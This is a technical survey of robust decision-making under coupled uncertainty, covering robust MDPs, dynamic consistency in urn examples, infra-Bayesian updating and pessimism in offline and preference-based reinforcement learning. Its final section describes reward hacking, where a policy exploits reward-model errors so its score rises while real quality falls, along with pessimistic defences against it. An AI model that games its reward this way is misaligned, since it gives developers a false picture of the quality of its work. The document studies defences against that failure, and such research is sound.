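Under either kernel alone, the agent could improve by waiting more in the dangerous room. But the dangerous room is different under each kernel, so a change that improves the result under one worsens it under the other. Li and colleagues overlook this kind of conflict when they claim to find a near-optimal policy in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. Their proof assumes that if a mixture of gradients from several worst kernels is small, one of those gradients must be small, but large gradients can cancel. The convergence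 rate that Kumar and colleagues give for finding the best policy relies on an earlier theorem with the same false conclusion. Neither problem affects either group's methods for evaluating a fixed policy.

Finding an exactly optimal policy can be NP-hard with only two kernels, as an earlier section explained. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy for a finite list of kernels is NP-hard. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, total costs range from 0 to 10, and even getting within 3.6 of the best guarantee is hard. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any policy can keep several costs below fixed limits, even if the uncertainty about transitions is sa-rectangular.

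Either of two conditions restores subgradient dominance, provided the run can start in any state. The first is that each policy has a unique worst kernel, which holds when the kernel is known and only the costs are uncertain. The second is that one of each policy's worst kernels is the worst for every action in every state, which holds for sa-rectangular sets and factor models. It is not yet known whether subgradient dominance holds for s-rectangular sets, although dynamic programming solves those problems efficiently.

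A planner can also make the worst kernel unique by penalizing the adversary for moving away from an estimated kernel. This works for coupled convex sets if the penalty is strong enough. However, the penalty weakens the adversary, so the computed cost may be lower than the true worst case. To recover a guarantee, the planner has to add the largest penalty the adversary could have faced to the computed cost.

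A certified lower limit on a policy's value holds even if the planner failed to find the best policy. Failing to find the worst kernel is more serious, because the computed value may then be higher than the policy's true worst-case value.

### Long runs and continuous time

As an earlier section explained, a learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps is an optimal robust policy for the long-run average reward in a fixed environment. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* shows that if we take the best average reward possible under each kernel in the set, the policy's guaranteed reward is the lowest of these values. The agent can follow the policy without knowing this guarantee, but a planner who wants to state it still has to search the whole set for the lowest value.

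The average also doesn't show what happens early on. The paper therefore tracks an agent's transient value, which is its total reward so far minus what it would have received at the guaranteed average rate. Standard learning algorithms keep exploring, so their transient value can fall without limit. The paper's alternative starts with the best policy for the worst kernel and continually tests whether the observed transitions fit that kernel. If they don't, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer and use stricter tests, so false alarms become rarer. The transient value then never falls below a fixed limit. The method requires the planner to know the worst kernel in advance.

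Many physical systems change continuously instead of in steps. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe such a system by a differential equation with unknown parameters $\xi$,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f_\xi(t,x,u),$$

where $x$ is the state and $u$ the agent's action. The same parameters apply in every state, so the uncertainty is naturally coupled. Their main method uses repeated gradient steps to find bad parameters for the current policy, then improves the policy against them. When exact gradients are available, they prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each round.

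The proof assumes that the adversary's gradient is large whenever its parameters are far from the worst ones, so that its search cannot stall. Veeravalli and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may require a rectangular set, and that other sets may need a correction like the one in Li and colleagues' error bound. In experiments with neural-network models of the dynamics, their method outperformed algorithms designed for discrete steps. But the adversary in those experiments was a gradient search, so the policies were tested against the parameters it found, and worse ones may exist.

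## Will an agent with coupled uncertainty keep to its own plan?

A worst-case guarantee for a plan holds only if the agent carries the plan out. An agent that recalculates partway through may abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. In an earlier example, one unknown $p$ governed both the reward in one starting state and a gamble in the other. The best plan was to accept the gamble half the time, which guaranteed $\tfrac14$. Suppose the agent makes this plan before it knows where it will start, and then faces the gamble. If it recalculates the worst case at that point, it assumes $p=0$, which makes the gamble a sure loss, so it declines, even though always declining guarantees only 0.

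An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best when the later steps arrive. An agent that maximises expected return under a single probability distribution, and updates that distribution by Bayes' rule, is dynamically consistent, but an agent that plans for the worst case over a coupled set may not be.

### A change of mind about an urn

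*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) illustrates the problem using the urn from the first section, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who used such urns to show that people tend to prefer bets with known odds. Here the agent believes that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue, so the probability $\alpha$ of drawing a blue ball is between $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac12$. Its credal set contains one distribution for each value of $\alpha$.

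Someone draws a ball, and the agent can bet either that it is red or green, or that it is blue or green. The agent then learns whether the ball is green and can change its bet.

At the start, the blue-or-green bet wins with probability $\tfrac23$ whatever $\alpha$ is. The red-or-green bet wins with probability $1-\alpha$, which could be as low as $\tfrac12$, so the agent prefers the blue-or-green bet. If it learns that the ball is not green, it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is again $\frac{1/3}{1/3+\alpha}$, which lies between $\tfrac25$ and $\tfrac23$, so the probability of blue lies between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac35$.

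| Bet | Worst case at the start | Worst case if the ball is not green |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent now prefers red. It could have predicted this, since both bets win if the ball is green, and red looks better if it is not. But this policy wins only if the ball is red or green, which guarantees $\tfrac12$ instead of the $\tfrac23$ that the agent calculated at the start for the plan it will not carry out.

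The reversal happens because the agent loses a hedge. A shortage of blue balls means a surplus of green ones, so the unknown mix does not affect the odds of the initial bet on blue or green. After the agent learns that the ball is not green, its new calculation still includes the possible shortage of blue balls but not the surplus of green ones.

### Making worst cases fit together

The economists' remedy is to require a rectangular set. Epstein and Schneider define rectangularity on a tree of possible histories. At each point in the tree, every distribution in the set gives probabilities for the next piece of information and for what follows it. The set is rectangular if the next-step probabilities of one member, combined with the later probabilities of any others, always give another member of the set. The worst-case value $V_t$ of a plan at time $t$ then satisfies

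$$V_t=u(c_t)+\beta\,\min_{m}\,\mathbb{E}_m[V_{t+1}],$$

where $u(c_t)$ is the value of what the agent consumes at time $t$, $\beta$ is a discount factor, and $m$ ranges over the possible next-step distributions. The agent can find its plan by working backwards, and it has no reason to depart from the plan later.

Epstein and Schneider also prove a converse. Suppose that at every point in the tree, an agent judges plans by their worst case and cares only about what can still happen. Under some technical conditions, it is dynamically consistent only if its set is rectangular and it updates each member by Bayes' rule. The theorem resembles the familiar result that an agent with a single distribution is dynamically consistent if and only if it uses Bayes' rule.

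If the agent's set is coupled, it can replace the set with its rectangular extension. For the urn, the adversary may then use a different $\alpha$ at each stage. The worst case for blue or green combines the lowest chance of green with the lowest chance of blue after that:

$$\tfrac16+\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac49.$$

For red or green it is $\tfrac16+\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac25=\tfrac12$. The agent now prefers red or green from the start and never changes its mind, but it still guarantees only $\tfrac12$, the same as if it had changed its mind. Rectangularity makes the agent's first judgement agree with its later one, but the agent no longer recognizes the better plan as better.

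Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that the original preference for blue or green is intuitive, and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, though they consider it natural in many others. One of their examples is a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only a range for the probability of going up. If nothing links the probability at one step to the next, the set is rectangular without any enlargement. The range may also depend on the history so far, so an agent with a rectangular set can still learn.

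Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is red. It knows that the probability of red is $\tfrac13$ and that the chance of blue, given that the ball is not red, lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. Since the first number does not restrict the second, the original set is already rectangular for this order, and the agent keeps to its initial bet.

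The condition also appears in other fields, sometimes under different names. In mathematical finance, Freddy Delbaen called such sets m-stable. Other authors call them stable under pasting, because attaching one member's later probabilities to another's earlier ones gives another member of the set. Frank Riedel's *Dynamic coherent risk measures* (2004) uses a condition of this kind to keep assessments of financial risk consistent over time. Alexander Shapiro has studied rectangular sets in stochastic programming, which optimises decisions made in stages under uncertainty.

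### The price of the larger set

The rectangular extension can contain distributions that the agent has good reason to reject. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) apply a test proposed in 1952 by the statistician I. J. Good, under which planning for the worst case is reasonable only if the worst-case distribution is believable. The extended set for the urn fails this test because its worst distribution for the blue-or-green bet describes an urn with 50 red, 25 blue and 15 green balls, and the agent knows that 30 are red.

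Hansen and Sargent add that the resulting plan can be inadmissible, meaning that another plan is at least as good under every distribution in the original set and better under at least one. The boat's planner chose an inadmissible plan when it took the canal, because the river was better at every possible water level.

The objection is strongest when the planner suspects that a model is slightly wrong but doesn't know where. Hansen and Sargent represent this suspicion by limiting the relative entropy between the model and the truth. They show that the rectangular extension of such a set admits almost any model, so plans based on it are implausibly cautious.

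Suppose, for example, that a run takes one of 1,000 equally likely branches and then ends with a fair coin toss, which the agent wins if the coin lands heads. The planner allows every distribution whose relative entropy from this model is at most 0.01. Making the coin certain to land tails on a single branch adds only $\tfrac{1}{1000}\ln2$, or about 0.0007, of relative entropy because the run rarely takes that branch, so the original set includes such a change on any one branch. The rectangular extension includes the change on all branches at once, although the relative entropy is then 0.69, or 69 times the limit. The agent's guaranteed probability of winning is 43% over the original set and 0 over the extension.

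Hansen and Sargent's alternative is to charge the adversary for departing from the model. In the simplest version, with one baseline model $\hat P$ and no discounting, the planner computes

$$V_\theta=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{return}]+\theta\,D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\right\},$$

where $D$ is relative entropy and $\theta$ sets the size of the charge. The relative entropy of a whole run is the sum of the relative entropies at its steps, each weighted by the chance of reaching that step. The planner can therefore apply the charge one step at a time, which restores both the backward recursion and dynamic consistency.

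For every distribution $Q$, the expected return is at least $V_\theta-\theta D(Q\|\hat P)$, so the penalised value $V_\theta$ gives a guarantee once the penalty is subtracted. In the coin example, $\theta=3.5$ gives a penalised value of 0.464. Subtracting $3.5\times0.01$ gives 0.429, which matches the true worst case of 43%. A poor choice of $\theta$ would give a valid but lower guarantee.

Hansen and Sargent still use a rectangular set for what they call structured models, which have a few parameters that may vary over time in unknown ways. They reserve the penalty for the suspicion that all these models are wrong.

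Epstein and Schneider had already answered part of the objection. They distinguish the set of distributions that an agent considers possible from the set that describes how it chooses. On this view, the agent doesn't consider an urn with 50 red balls possible. That distribution is in the second set only because the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, and the rectangular extension is the smallest set that accommodates such reasoning. This is a fair defence of the agent's beliefs, but the guarantee remains just as pessimistic.

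### Giving up something else

To avoid the larger set, an agent has to give up another attractive property. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* shows that an agent can fully have only two of three properties: complete freedom in how it treats ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism. A consequentialist agent bases each choice only on what can still happen, and ignores payoffs it might have received if events had gone differently. Epstein and Schneider's remedy restricts how the agent can treat ambiguity by excluding coupled sets.

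Siniscalchi prefers to drop dynamic consistency. His agent knows that its preferences will change and chooses its first step accordingly. This is called consistent planning. With the urn, the agent foresees that it will switch to red if it learns that the ball is not green. Given the choice, it would fix its bet now rather than wait for that information, because the guarantee is $\tfrac23$ if it commits and $\tfrac12$ if it waits. It would therefore give up as much as a sixth of the prize to avoid free information.

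Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that most economists would consider such aversion to information absurd or irrational. They count it as evidence against treating the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem as rational. One of their examples is in effect the same urn, with a prize of 10 and no limits on the mix of blue and green. An agent that commits at once can guarantee an expected payoff of 6.67. If it waits, it will choose red unless the ball is green, which guarantees an expected payoff of only 3.33.

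Siniscalchi replies that the agent turns down the information to stay committed to its plan. The agent values information, as anyone does, but here the information comes with an opportunity to abandon a good plan. If the agent could bind itself in advance to a response, it would lose nothing by hearing the same news. He adds that no fundamental rule of rationality requires an agent to be embarrassed by this trade-off if it has thought the matter over and stands by its preferences. He agrees with his critics that agents that neither foresee their changes of mind nor guard against them can end up with an outcome that is worse in every case than one they could have had.

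Hanany and Klibanoff explore the remaining option, dropping consequentialism, in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007). In their example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow and then bets on black or red. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, then at the start the bet on black guarantees a $\tfrac13$ chance of winning and the bet on red guarantees 0, so the agent plans to bet on black. If a yellow ball would have paid the full prize under either bet, black guarantees $\tfrac13$ and red guarantees $\tfrac23$, so the agent plans to bet on red.

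When the agent bets, the urn, the news and the available prizes are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid, yet an agent that keeps to its plan must bet on black in one and on red in the other. Hanany and Klibanoff study update rules that have this effect. Under these rules, the agent's updated preferences depend on its original plan and on the whole decision problem.

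Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this kind of behaviour too, and compare it to letting sunk costs affect a decision. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings. Epstein and Schneider make a similar complaint about an earlier model by Hansen, Sargent and their coauthors. They compare two savers who have the same wealth and face the same prices from now on. Their situations differ only in a price that would have applied in an event that did not occur. In that model, the two can still choose differently, because the set of distributions each considers depends on the original plan.

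An agent meant to deliver a worst-case guarantee can sensibly let its choices depend on what its plan would have earned in events that did not occur. The guarantee covers the whole plan, and those earnings are part of what makes the plan safe.

### Recording what was at stake elsewhere

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making from AI alignment research, builds this dependence into the update. Alexander Appel (Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), designed it for agents whose environment is too complex to describe completely, since it includes the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents. Such an agent may have no hypothesis that is exactly true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of possibilities, so it can specify one property of the environment, such as that every second bit in a sequence is 0, and leave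 the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

Appel and Kosoy use a coin to show why such an agent needs a new way of updating. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in:

- In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

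Suppose the agent can't randomise. It should say "tails" when the coin lands tails, since that helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If it also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" when the coin lands heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The best plan is therefore always to say "tails", which guarantees an expected value of at least 0.5.

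If the coin lands heads, ordinary updating leaves both environments equally plausible, because heads had a probability of one half in each. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update also records what the agent would have earned in expectation on the branch that did not occur, which is $\tfrac12\times1=0.5$ in COPY and $\tfrac12\times0.5=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. The agent adds the relevant amount to half the reward it can still earn, because the coin had a one-half chance of landing heads.

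| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. In general, it stores each possibility as a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is an amount of reward already settled. On observing an event $L$, it makes the change

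$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\left(\lambda\mu\mathbf{1}_L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[(1-\mathbf{1}_L)\,g\right]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_L$ is 1 if $L$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is the return from the whole history. The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation, without scaling their probabilities back up to 1. The second adds the expected return from all the others. The agent then rescales the whole set, but this does not change how it ranks its options.

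This update ensures dynamic consistency because each pair's score, before rescaling, always equals the expected return of the whole plan in that environment. The agent therefore makes the same comparison as it did at the start and reaches the same answer, whether or not the set is rectangular.

With the same update, the agent also keeps its bet on the urn. If the ball is not green, the distribution with parameter $\alpha$ has weight $\tfrac13+\alpha$, and the agent records $\tfrac23-\alpha$ for the chance that it would have won with a green ball. Betting on blue adds $\alpha$, for a total of $\tfrac23$ whatever $\alpha$ is. Betting on red adds $\tfrac13$, for a total of $1-\alpha$, which could be as low as $\tfrac12$. The agent keeps its bet on blue because it still counts the chance that it would have won with green.

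In Siniscalchi's terms, the infra-Bayesian agent has given up consequentialism, because what it should do now can depend on what it would have done had events gone differently. Suppose the coin-watching agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" when the coin landed tails. The recorded amount for COPY would then be 0 instead of 0.5. When the coin landed heads, saying "tails" would give a worst case of 0 and saying "heads" would give 0.25, so "heads" would be the right answer. The agent therefore has to know both its own policy and the rewards on branches that never happened.

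Nor does the update make a good plan any easier to find, and finding one can be NP-hard even with two possible kernels.

### Markov decision processes with credal sets

Infra-Bayesian theory also has a version of the MDP, called the crisp supra-MDP. This model assigns each state $s$ and action $a$ a credal set $T(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions. "Crisp" means that sets of distributions describe the uncertainty, with no recorded rewards attached.

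In one example, conservationists decide each year whether to run an anti-poaching programme for a population of Sumatran tigers. With the programme, the chance of local extinction is 6%. Without it, the chance could be anywhere from 8% to 20%, depending on how well the tiger groups' habitats are connected.

By definition, the adversary in a supra-MDP may choose any distribution in $T(s,a)$ at each step, given the current state and action. Its choice may depend on the whole history, but does not limit its choices at other steps. A supra-MDP is therefore an sa-rectangular model of a time-varying environment, even though infra-Bayesian updating does not need rectangular sets. As usual for such models, the agent can plan backwards with the robust Bellman equation, and some stationary policy is optimal in a discounted infinite run with finitely many states and actions.

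Planners can use supra-MDPs to simplify a large MDP by merging states. The credal set for a merged state contains the next-state distributions of all the original states in it and their mixtures. A guarantee for the smaller model also holds in the original, but merging can add the pessimism that earlier sections described. Suppose a device always alternates between two conditions, in which it fails with probability 0.1 and 0.3. It survives two steps with probability $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. If the planner merges the conditions, the adversary can choose 0.3 both times, and the guarantee falls to 0.49.

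The planner can preserve the links between states by using a supra-POMDP, in which the agent does not see the full state. The environment's identity becomes a hidden part of the state, as in multi-environment MDPs, and the adversary picks that identity at the start. A supra-POMDP can represent any set of environments, including a coupled one, but planning becomes harder.

Researchers have also studied how fast an agent can learn in a supra-MDP when it does not know the credal sets and the task restarts every $H$ steps. They measure regret against the best worst-case value, the reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets. This is a lower standard than the one used in an earlier section, which was the best policy for the true environment. It suits an adversary that can change its behaviour at any time.

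Tian and colleagues, in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, give an efficient algorithm for a class of games that includes these tasks. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $E$ episodes, its regret is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt[3]{SAE^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on the number of episodes, with a bound of order

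$$H\sqrt{S^3AE}.$$

If the number of episodes increases a thousandfold, the bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of 10 in the first formula and about 32 in the second. However, the second bound grows faster with the number of states. It is an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt E$ with only polynomial dependence on $H$, $S$ and $A$.

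### A first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores only the extreme points of its set, which is enough because the update never creates new ones. It can handle repeated decisions with a finite number of outcomes, but not problems where its actions can change the state.

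In four tests with two slot machines each, the agent had a single pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, so the adversary had nothing to choose. The agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In a further test, the machines' chances of paying out could change every round, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first machine and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents in the test, but those agents began certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

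The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which it can take only the first of two boxes or take both. The second box always contains 1. A predictor has already put 10 in the first box if it expected the agent to leave the second, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the first box earns more on average if the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. However, it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had no beliefs to update.

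In the most informative experiment, one machine paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the better machine was also a trap, because choosing it carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which machine was better, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky. The table shows regret compared with an agent that knows the true world. Its Bayesian figures are for agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

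| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly assumed the world was almost certainly safe, but no better than one with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution led to high regret. Each play of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such plays, compared with one for the Bayesian agent.

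Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and they leave planning over several linked steps to future work. The experiments also leave the special update largely untested, because they compare the agent only with Bayesian agents. None of these agents planned for the worst case while updating each distribution in the ordinary way. A comparison with such an agent would show how much of the benefit comes from recording rewards on other branches and how much comes from caution alone.

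## When an agent's goal or model is learned, should the worst case be taken case by case or once?

Developers often cannot write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they let it learn a goal from data. For a language model, they usually collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model, which scores any response to any prompt. The reward model will be wrong in places, and a policy trained to score highly tends to exploit those errors. Its score then keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. A common defence is pessimism, which means judging the policy by the lowest reward still plausible given the data.

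Suppose that several reward functions $r_i$ fit the data, and let $\pi(x)$ be the policy's response to prompt $x$. A pessimistic developer can compute either

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_i r_i(x,\pi(x))\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r_i(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

The left expression, known as pointwise pessimism, uses the lowest plausible score for each prompt separately, while the right expression uses a single worst-case reward function for the whole policy. The pointwise value is the worst case over the rectangular extension of the set of reward functions, so it can never exceed the value on the right.

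### Two prompts and two reward models

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the policy can give either a bold or a safe answer to each. Two reward models give the safe answer the same score but give the bold one different scores.

| Answer and scoring rule | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, model A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bold, model B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bold, lower score for each prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
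| Safe, either model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The bold policy is worth 0 under pointwise pessimism, so the developer chooses the safe policy. If a single worst model is used instead, the bold policy is worth 0.5 and the developer chooses it.

If one model is right about both prompts, the bold policy earns 0.5 whichever model that is, so it is the better choice. But a different model might be right about each prompt, perhaps because different people judged the two subjects. If model B is right about the first prompt and model A about the second, the bold policy earns nothing and the safe one is better.

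The guarantee of 0.5 also depends on how often each prompt comes up. If the first prompt's share falls below 40% or rises above 60%, the bold policy's worst case drops below 0.4. And 0.5 is an average across the two prompts, one of which gets a worthless answer every time. A developer who needs every answer to be acceptable should use the pointwise minimum even if a single model is right for every prompt.

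If one model is right on every prompt, a single human judgement of how good the bold answer to the first prompt is would show which model that is. The policy could then be bold on one prompt and safe on the other, for an average of 0.7. If errors can differ by prompt, the same judgement gives information only about the first prompt.

### A minimum for each step or for the whole route

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider both kinds of minimum in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass, but forgets that there might be lava. The training environment contained no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot should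 consider it just as plausible as the one the designer wrote.

The robot samples reward functions from its posterior and looks for a route $\xi$ that does well in the worst case. If $w$ is a sampled list of weights and $\phi(s_t)$ describes the terrain at step $t$, it can solve either

$$\max_\xi\min_w\sum_t w^\top\phi(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\xi\sum_t\min_w w^\top\phi(s_t).$$

The left problem uses one worst reward function for the whole route, while the right one allows a different reward function at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that choosing the worst reward function at each step is more conservative. But it was also substantially more robust when they compared planning methods before their main experiment, so they presumably used it there. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also lists both options.

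They suspect that the advantage comes from using a limited number of samples. A single worst-case reward function can penalise every dangerous terrain on a route only if one sample penalises them all, whereas the step-by-step minimum can take each penalty from a different sample. Suppose there are two dangerous terrains, and each sampled reward function penalises each of them with probability 10%, independently. Among 20 samples, the chance that each terrain is penalised by at least one sample is 77%, but the chance that at least one sample penalises both is 18%.

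This argument for the pointwise minimum holds even though there is only one true reward function. The samples may not include anything close to it, and recombining them can supply a combination of penalties that no single sample has.

Both kinds of minimum need a reference point. Adding a constant to every feature makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change a worst-case choice. If the robot sets the features of one action to zero, that action is worth 0 under every reward function, so the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best. They warn that even with a good reference point, a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar will avoid unexpected treasure as well as lava.

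### Values that have to fit together

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot collect more data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a pointwise method. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains its recursion, which amounts to

$$q_t(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}(s')-\Gamma_t(s,a).$$

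The first two terms estimate the reward at step $t$ and the value of what follows. The penalty $\Gamma_t(s,a)$ is large for actions that the data rarely cover. The method subtracts this penalty at every state and action, so the penalties add up over the run even if no single plausible environment is that bad everywhere.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism only to the starting state. They consider functions $f$ that assign a value to every state and action. Their method keeps the functions that nearly satisfy a given policy's Bellman equation on the data, and solves

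$$\max_\pi\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi}f(s_0,\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ is the set of functions it kept for policy $\pi$. A function can give the start a low value only if the values of later steps, together with the recorded rewards, support it.

The improvement shows up in the error bounds. If the values are linear in $d$ known features and there are few possible actions, the bounds after $n$ observations are, ignoring logarithms, of order

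$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{n}}\quad\text{for the pointwise method and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\quad\text{for theirs.}$$

With 100 features, the pointwise bound requires about 100 times as much data to guarantee the same accuracy. But these bounds are upper limits on the error, so they do not prove that the pointwise method performs that much worse. Xie and colleagues left experiments to future work.

Their method is also too slow to use directly, because it has to evaluate every policy pessimistically. They offer a practical version, but its error bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for linear values and $n^{-1/5}$ in general. Halving the bound takes 4 times as much data with the original method, but with the practical one it takes 8 times as much for linear values and 32 times as much in general.

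*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a method using the single worst model can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as a good policy if the data cover that policy, even if they don't cover every policy the agent might consider. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses Xie and colleagues' method as a component in learning from human preferences.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that it matters whether an agent picks the worst model separately for each action or once, before choosing an action. Suppose one model values actions $x$ and $y$ at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0.97 and 0.99. An agent that judges each action by its worst model chooses $x$, which is worth at least 0.97. An agent that first picks the model whose best action is worth least, then takes that action, chooses $y$, which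 is worth 0 if the first model is true. The paper's example has the same pattern, with a possible loss of at most 0.02 for the first rule and 1 for the second.

### Pessimism about human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists known features of prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\theta$ is unknown. From the comparisons they compute an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a confidence region around it. They then judge each policy by the worst $\theta$ in the region, using the same $\theta$ for all prompts. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, its pessimistic value is

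$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;c\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The vector $v$ is a reference point, $c$ is the radius of the region, and the norm is large in directions that the comparisons hardly cover. The formula averages the features before measuring the uncertainty, so uncertainty in opposite directions on different prompts cancels. A pointwise method would measure the uncertainty for each prompt and then average, which never gives a smaller penalty. With 100 prompts that depend on unrelated features, the pointwise penalty can be ten times as large, as can the loss over the extension of the ellipsoid for 100 estimated rewards.

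Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their policy falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ depends on the range of possible rewards. (If the comparisons leave some direction uncovered, the full bound adds a small correction.) The data therefore need to cover the best policy's average features, but not its features on each prompt.

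The reference point $v$ matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Comparing two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ provides no information about the first feature, so with $v=0$ the uncertainty about either response can be arbitrarily large. With $v=(1,0)$ the shared feature cancels, and the uncertainty about the better-covered difference is at most 1.

They also describe a problem with four possible actions where an agent that trusts $\hat\theta$ loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic agent's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This is strong evidence for pessimism, but not for using a single worst model, because the two kinds of minimum are the same when a problem has only one prompt and one answer, as this one does.

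Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the pointwise minimum in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and gave each response the lowest of the five scores. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality. In some tests they also reversed 25% of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

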